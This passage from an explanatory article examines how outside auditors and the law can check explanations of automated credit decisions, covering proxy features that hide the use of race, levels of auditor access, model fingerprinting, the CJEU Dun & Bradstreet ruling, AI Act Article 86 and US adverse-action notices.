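Each percentage comes from only about ten answers, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. In their written reasons, the students mostly discussed whether race and gender appeared, even though the researchers had warned them that the summaries showed only correlations.

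A summary can leave out race and still match the model's predictions because other features in the data are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case in which two features, one forbidden and one permitted, always have the same value. A model that uses the forbidden feature and a summary that uses the permitted one then give the same prediction for every real person.

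Verified counterfactuals would expose this substitution, because changing only the forbidden feature could reverse the decision and changing only the permitted one would not. But a provider could still hide it by choosing which counterfactuals to show.

The other six students could explore the model by asking for different summaries, such as one organised by race, and only one of them trusted the model. The group is too small to prove much, but the result supports letting reviewers ask their own questions. The experiment did not test counterfactuals. Later studies of language models' self-explanations have tested whether readers can predict a model's answers, not whether they would approve a model they should reject.

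### What each kind of access allows

| What the auditor has | What she can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations sent to applicants | Whether they are consistent with each other and with known decisions | Whether the recommended changes would win approval |
| Queries to the model | Whether a given change reverses a given decision and, if features have few possible values, whether any permitted change does | How the model treats records that nobody submits |
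| The model's weights | The nearest counterfactual, or a proof that none exists, if the model is small enough for an exact solver | Whether other software alters the data first |
| Weights, software and training data | Whether the lender follows its stated method, and how other equally accurate models would decide | How hard the changes are for real people, and whether they improve outcomes |

Even with full access, the auditor can't determine which of many true explanations is the correct one. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model has no single correct explanation. She can check that the lender applied its stated method properly, but she may have no grounds to object to the method itself.

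She also has to confirm that the lender uses the model she examined. Rerunning past applications and comparing the results with the real decisions would reveal a crude substitution, but might miss a similar model that differs mainly on counterfactuals. A more reliable check would be for the lender's system to record a digital fingerprint of the model with every decision. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model file, and it changes whenever the file does. After an update, she would have to repeat the audit unless a certificate covered both the change and the property she had tested.

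### What the law requires

Legal duties to explain mainly benefit the person affected by a decision. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right of this kind.

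According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company must describe its procedure and principles clearly enough for people to understand which of their data it used. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The company does not have to disclose the complete algorithm. According to a commentary by CDBF, a centre for banking and financial law in Geneva, showing how changes in the data would affect the result is a good method. A counterfactual explanation could therefore help a lender comply, though the lender would still choose which counterfactual to give.

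Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including the system's role in the decision. Credit scoring counts as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that amendments adopted in June 2026 postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether the postponement covers Article 86. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the delay in the original proposal as applying to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter.

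In the United States, lenders use an adverse-action notice to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires. A lender could send an accurate notice to every refused applicant without letting an outside auditor query its model.
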